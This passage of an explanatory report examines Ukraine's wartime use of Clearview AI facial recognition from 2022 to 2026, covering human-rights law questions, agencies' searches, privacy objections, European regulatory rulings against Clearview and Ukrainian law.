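A state owes Convention rights only to people within its jurisdiction. This normally means people on its territory, and Ukraine controlled neither the relatives in Russia nor the places where they lived. Recent judgments have widened the exceptions, but it is not clear that they cover these relatives. In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had exercised authority and control over the people it attacked in Ukraine, even outside the areas it occupied. Khachatryan (2025), in *The Judgment in Ukraine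 and the Netherlands v. Russia*, explained that the Court relied on the planned and sustained nature of the attacks. A message to a phone is not an attack of that kind. Three months later, in *Case of Storimans-Verhulst and Others v. Russia* (2025), the Court again found that Russia had no jurisdiction during the five days of active fighting in its 2008 war with Georgia, so the older, narrower approach has survived.

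A surveillance case is more promising for the relatives. In September 2023 the Court decided that Britain owed Article 8 duties to two people living abroad, because it had intercepted and examined their communications on British territory. *(Still) Challenging mass interception from outside the UK*, by the campaign group Privacy International, quotes the Court's reasoning that the injury to privacy also occurs where the interception and searching take place. By analogy, a Russian mother might complain that officials in Ukraine had searched for her face and examined her profile. The analogy helps much less with the claim Graf and Neumann made, because the mother suffers the shock of the photograph in Russia, where she opens it.

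Whether an act is attributable to a state is a separate question from jurisdiction. Graf and Neumann blurred attribution by referring to the senders variously as the IT Army, Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian forces. In the July 2025 judgment, the Court treated the separatists in eastern Ukraine as organs of the Russian state because they depended completely on its support. Volunteers working from their own computers are unlikely to meet that test. International law also attributes conduct to a state if people acted on its instructions or under its direction or control. General guidance to the IT Army would probably not be enough, and a claimant would need evidence that officials directed these particular messages. Ton-That says he was assured that this was not the official procedure, which is evidence against such direction.

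Ukraine would still bear some responsibility even if the IT Army acted alone. As Grote noted, states must ensure that their whole population respects the Geneva Conventions, so a government that knew its volunteers were breaking the rules could not ignore the violations. The messages and pictures that Mintsyfra apparently sent itself are attributable to Ukraine because a ministry is part of the state. A relative who received one of those would have a simpler case than one contacted by the IT Army.

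Finally, Ukraine could invoke its derogation, a formal notice that it is suspending some Convention rights during the war. The Council of Europe's *Note verbale* (2022) reproduces the notice of 28 February 2022, sent weeks before Fedorov's announcement. The notice includes Article 8 and expressly mentions using confidential information about people without their consent. It leaves out Article 3, which no state may suspend.

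The derogation does not settle the Article 8 claim. The notice lists 23 martial-law measures, including curfews, document checks and control of telecommunications, but none involves writing to enemy soldiers' families. A derogation must also be strictly necessary, proportionate and consistent with the state's other international obligations, according to *The Right to Derogate from Human Rights Obligations During War*. If the messages breached the First Geneva Convention, the derogation could not excuse them.

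Ukraine narrowed the notice in April 2024 by reducing its list of restrictions, its Foreign Ministry told Ukrinform. A January 2025 update, recorded in a Dutch government treaty register (Overheid.nl, *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Fundamental Freedoms*), still listed Article 8 among the suspended provisions. But a court would have to apply the original, broader notice to the messages of spring 2022.

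## Wider wartime use and the privacy dispute, 2022 to 2026

Within weeks of receiving Clearview, Ukrainian officials were also using it to search for living people, including travellers, prisoners and suspected collaborators. Many of them were Ukrainians, and a wrong match could put one of them in custody.

### How fast use grew

By early April 2022, users at the first five agencies had run more than 5,000 searches, according to IAPP's *Facial recognition use amid Russian invasion of Ukraine raises privacy concerns* (2022). A year later Ton-That told Ukrinform that 14 agencies were using the software. In November 2023 Bergengruen reported more than 1,500 users at 18 agencies, including the border guards, the State Bureau of Investigation and the prosecutor's office for Crimea. The company counted at least 350,000 searches in 20 months, or about 575 a day, more than twice the rate of the first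 weeks. Neither the company nor the government appears to have published newer totals.

Officials also said that Clearview had helped them identify more than 230,000 Russian soldiers and officials who took part in the invasion. That is about 380 people a day, which fits Tymchenko's remark about identifying hundreds daily but is hard to reconcile with the number of searches. If each identification came from its own search, two in three of the 350,000 searches would have had to name a new Russian. But the searches also covered Ukrainians without papers, missing children and drug suspects, and some must have failed. Officials may have counted men they found indirectly, for example by identifying one soldier and then finding his comrades among his online friends. They have not published their method, so the figure remains an official claim.

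Clearview was still giving Ukraine the software for free in November 2023, but at least one agency later paid for it. Prozorro's *Звіт про результати проведення процедури закупівлі* (2025), a record from the state procurement platform, shows that the Bureau of Economic Security signed a contract on 16 September 2025 for a single access for one year, at a price of 1,080,000 hryvnias (about $26,000). The only bidder was a computer forensics company in Kyiv. The record does not include the purpose of the purchase.

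### Checkpoints, lost papers and unidentified bodies

At a checkpoint, an officer can search Clearview for a traveller's face and compare the name on the traveller's papers with the names on the pages it finds. Ton-That told Ukrinform that this had exposed people moving between regions on false documents. He did not say how many, or what else an officer had to establish before detaining someone. Officials are most likely to act on a match alone at checkpoints, because they have to decide quickly and may have no other evidence.

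The risk is much lower when someone wants to be identified. The National Police told Ton-That they had used Clearview to help identify more than a thousand citizens who had lost their documents. The police can check a suggested name by asking the person about their address, relatives or work. Ton-That also described a man listed as missing who remembered nothing about himself, so the police had to verify his identity from information online.

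When Ukraine recovered occupied territory, the National Police used Clearview to search the faces of people who had died without identity papers. A likely name could lead police to a family in Ukraine who could provide a DNA sample or dental records, an advantage they lacked with Russian soldiers. Ton-That did not say how often police sought these samples or records.

### Suspects

In *CEO of the American company Clearview AI, whose product identified invaders* (2023), the Ministry of Internal Affairs of Ukraine described the software as a tool for identifying people while documenting war crimes. A search usually starts with a video or photograph of an unknown soldier. In one case, a camera in Belarus filmed a Russian soldier sending looted goods home. Investigators identified him with a face search, and witnesses then recognised him.

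In this case, the match was a lead that other evidence supported. But a witness's recognition is only partly independent of the software. A face search returns people who resemble the person in the photograph, so a witness who sees only the top result may be misled by the same resemblance. The identification is stronger if the witness has to pick the man out from several similar faces, or if records place his unit in the town at the time.

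For years, prosecutors for Crimea could not verify the identities of low-ranking members of the Crimean Self-Defence, a militia that had helped Russia occupy the peninsula. Ihor Ponochovnyi, the head of the prosecutors' office, told Bergengruen that they quickly identified more than 70 of them with Clearview. The authorities could then arrest these men if they entered Ukrainian-controlled territory. The office had been investigating with open sources since 2014, so it probably had other material to check the names against. Ponochovnyi gave no number of arrests or convictions.

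The border guards identified the widest range of people with Clearview, more than 10,000 in total by April 2023. Ukrinform's *Facial recognition tool helps Ukraine identify war criminals* mentioned Russian troops, accomplices, traitors and people who had taken children to Russia. The Ministry of Internal Affairs of Ukraine also listed Ukrainians in captivity, Russian propagandists and people involved in "criminal and administrative offenses". Administrative offences are minor violations that are not crimes. The ministry did not say how many of the 10,000 fell into each group.

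Other searches had even less to do with the battlefield. The State Bureau of Investigation used the software to identify Ukrainian business owners who had kept working with Russian companies after the invasion, as well as drug dealers. Some agencies used it to counter propaganda, according to Ton-That. They searched the faces of supposedly ordinary Russians who appeared with Vladimir Putin at public events and found that some were soldiers or security officers. They also checked Ukrainians who falsely claimed to have lived through the occupation.

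Tymchenko told Bergengruen that Russian soldiers had begun covering their faces even in summer because they knew Ukraine could identify them. That may be true of some, but soldiers also wear masks to keep out dust or to hide from ordinary cameras. Tymchenko cited no prisoner or document that confirmed his explanation.

### Abducted children

The prosecutor's office for Crimea also searched for children whom Russia had taken from Ukrainian orphanages and shelters. Clearview had copied family photographs from Russian social media, and some showed the missing children. Ponochovnyi said his office had identified 198 children this way, confirmed that they were in Russia or occupied territory, and identified their adoptive parents. The border guards told Ton-That they had identified 50 people involved in abductions.

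Finding deported children is the most sympathetic use of the software, and probably no other method could easily replace it. Ukraine cannot see Russian records, so it may be unable to trace a child who has been given a new name and family. But locating children does not bring them home, and Bergengruen did not report how many of the 198 had returned. Ukraine's government has counted more than 19,000 deported children, so the office had found about one in a hundred.

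These searches relied on the same practice that critics of Clearview object to. The prosecutors could find the children only because the company had copied pictures of children from family pages without asking anyone.

### The objections

Evan Greer, deputy director of the American digital rights group Fight for the Future, objected in the first weeks that facial recognition was expanding with little privacy oversight. Greer feared the war would make such surveillance seem normal. Other critics told The New York Times that technology companies could be taking advantage of a crisis.

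Ton-That's own statements support part of this criticism. He told Bergengruen that people appreciate the technology only "in times of crisis", and he expected its use in Ukraine to win over critics. He told Ukrinform that Clearview was considering Ukraine as a test site for new products. His motives do not make finding an abducted child less valuable, but they are a reason to be careful with success stories that come only from the company and its users.

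Tetiana Avdieieva, a lawyer at Digital Security Lab Ukraine in Kyiv, was more concerned about the Ukrainian state. She told Bergengruen that officials could later use such services to persecute activists or civil society, and that cooperation was already extending into peacetime systems. Russian forces might also gain access to the software by capturing a building or a computer. Clearview requires users to confirm their device, which gives some protection if a password is stolen but much less if soldiers seize the device itself. Avdieieva was describing risks and cited no case in which an official had targeted an activist.

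Advocates also asked how Ukraine was using the software and how long it stored the data, and said that officials were reluctant to answer. Storage is awkward for Clearview's defence because the audits that Ton-That presents as a safeguard against misuse require a record of each search. Over time, those records become a list of everyone the Ukrainian authorities have looked up.

Juan Espindola, a researcher at the National Autonomous University of Mexico, argued that governments at war will always find reasons to expand such tools, and that after the war "there will always be the threat". The drug cases and the minor offences handled by border guards are early signs of the expansion he predicted. They don't prove that it will continue after the war, and Ukraine has already withdrawn some of its emergency restrictions on rights. But while restrictions under martial law end when martial law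 does, Ukraine adopted Clearview without a specific statute, so no expiry date will force parliament to decide whether to keep it.

### Replies from the company and officials

Ton-That's main answer was that Clearview is not total surveillance. He told Ukrinform that officials do not run it constantly but use it after an event they need to analyse, and that "in this way, privacy is preserved". He contrasted this with China, where he said facial recognition is everywhere. His description fits a war crimes investigator with a video of a killing, but not a checkpoint, where an officer may search for a traveller's face before there is any sign of an offence. It also does not help the people in the database, whose pictures Clearview copied before anyone searched for them.

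Ton-That also supported regulation and said that Ukrainian users took care to verify what they found. But he told The Record that Clearview would cut off an agency only for an "egregious amount of abuse", which leaves supervision largely to each agency's own administrators. The people best placed to notice misuse therefore work for the agency it would embarrass, and Ton-That mentioned no outside body with access to the records.

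Ukrainian officials mostly answered by describing results. Andrii Kulalayev, who headed the State Bureau of Investigation's IT department, called Clearview "an integral part of our work". Fedorov had said at the start that "most of these use cases would not be public", according to Biometric Update's *Miami police use Clearview's facial recognition in shoplifting investigations*. A country at war has good reasons to hide some searches from its enemy, but much weaker reasons to hide general rules on storage, audits and complaints, which Ukraine could publish without revealing whom it was looking for.

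Mintsyfra does not appear to have replied directly to the privacy objections. The closest thing to a reply is general, non-binding guidance from March 2025, in which the ministry advised public servants to use AI lawfully and transparently, keep it under human control and treat it only as an aid.

In April 2023, after meeting Ton-That in Kyiv, Fedorov announced on Telegram that Clearview was ready to help build Ukraine's digital infrastructure, and named customs and banking as possible areas. Ton-That told Ukrinform that they had also discussed smart city systems and that he was considering opening an office in Kyiv.

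The arguments for wartime use do not easily justify the plan. A bank can check a customer's identity by comparing his face with his passport photograph, without needing billions of pictures of other people. The same is true of most passport checks. A customs officer looking for a smuggler under a false name might need a wider search, but Fedorov did not explain which kind of check he meant. It is unclear whether either project went ahead.

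### Rulings against Clearview in Europe

While Ukraine was expanding its use of Clearview, European regulators were trying to stop the company from collecting images of their residents' faces. Privacy groups had filed complaints in five countries in 2021. All five regulators found Clearview's practices unlawful and fined it, ordered it to delete data, or both, according to Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe*. Greece fined the company €20 million, the local newspaper Parianos Typos reported. France later added a penalty for not complying with its order.

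The rulings have been difficult to enforce against Clearview, an American company. In *60 miliard tváří*, an article for the Czech technology site Lupa.cz, Vlačihová called the case a test of Europe's tools for enforcing its data protection law and thought the test was going badly.

British tribunals have gone furthest in examining whether these laws apply to Clearview. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's privacy regulator, fined the company £7.5 million in May 2022 for scraping images of UK residents, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the ICO had no jurisdiction. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal reconsidered how far British and EU data protection law reaches and decided that the ICO did have jurisdiction, in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025). It did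 not decide whether the fine should stand and sent that question back, according to the law firm RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* (2026).

Clearview appealed, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. Crane (2026), in *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope*, expected the case to be of wide interest to data protection lawyers. The court does not appear to have given judgment by early December.

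*Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes the questions before the court, relying on the written argument of Privacy International, which supports the ICO. A company outside Britain falls under British data protection law if it monitors the behaviour of people in Britain. If the court finds that Clearview does this, the appeal fails. If it finds that only Clearview's customers do, it must decide whether Clearview's work is closely enough related to their monitoring. Clearview also argues that its work falls outside the law because its customers are foreign governments fighting crime or protecting national security. Privacy International replied that only the governments can claim that exemption.

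This last argument matters most for a service like the one in Ukraine. If Clearview wins on it, the ICO would have no authority over a private company that scraped British faces only for foreign police. Ukrainian officials could keep searching in either case, because the ICO has no authority over them. Losing British faces would hardly affect their work, since they identify Russians mainly from Russian sites. But Burt reported Clearview's argument that an order to delete data could end its business, presumably because a scraped picture seldom shows where the person lives. If the company is right, Ukraine could eventually lose the whole service because of a British ruling.

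### Ukrainian law and the position in 2026

Ukrainian privacy groups also warned that using Clearview could harm the country's bid to join the European Union. Ukraine became a candidate in June 2022, and candidates must align their laws with the EU's. In November 2024 parliament passed the first reading of a data protection bill modelled on European rules, but it needed another vote to become law.

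Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the web, which is how Clearview built its own. A police force could argue that the ban does not apply to it because it only searches such a database. The act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If Ukraine joined the EU, its army might therefore be able to keep using Clearview, but its police and economic crime investigators would find it much harder to justify their accounts.

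The University of Oxford's *Ukraine* (2026), an overview of AI in criminal justice, found that as of June 2026 the country had no dedicated statute and no AI provisions in its Criminal Procedure Code. General data protection law does apply. Ukrainian courts have refused to treat AI-generated content as evidence, but those rulings seem to be about text that lawyers took from AI tools. They do not settle how a court should treat an arrest that began with a face match.

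Police also have Safe City, a nationwide camera network that in some places can recognise a face in live video and alert officers. Human Rights Watch has criticised the lack of safeguards on such surveillance and cited cases where police officers had unauthorised access to data. Connecting these cameras to Clearview would change its use from searches after an event to the constant surveillance that Ton-That says his product avoids. The University of Oxford describes Safe City and Clearview as separate systems and reports no connection between them.

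Bill No. 11031, which would centralise and expand video surveillance, went to parliament in February 2024. One overview lists it both as withdrawn on 3 September 2025 and as still under consideration in June 2026. The withdrawal is probably correct, because it has an exact date. If so, existing cameras would still operate under rules that critics already consider too weak.

Ukrainian investigators were still using Clearview in June 2026. The Bureau of Economic Security's one-year licence was due to expire that September. Fedorov had left Mintsyfra in January to head the defence ministry, which had been an early user of Clearview.
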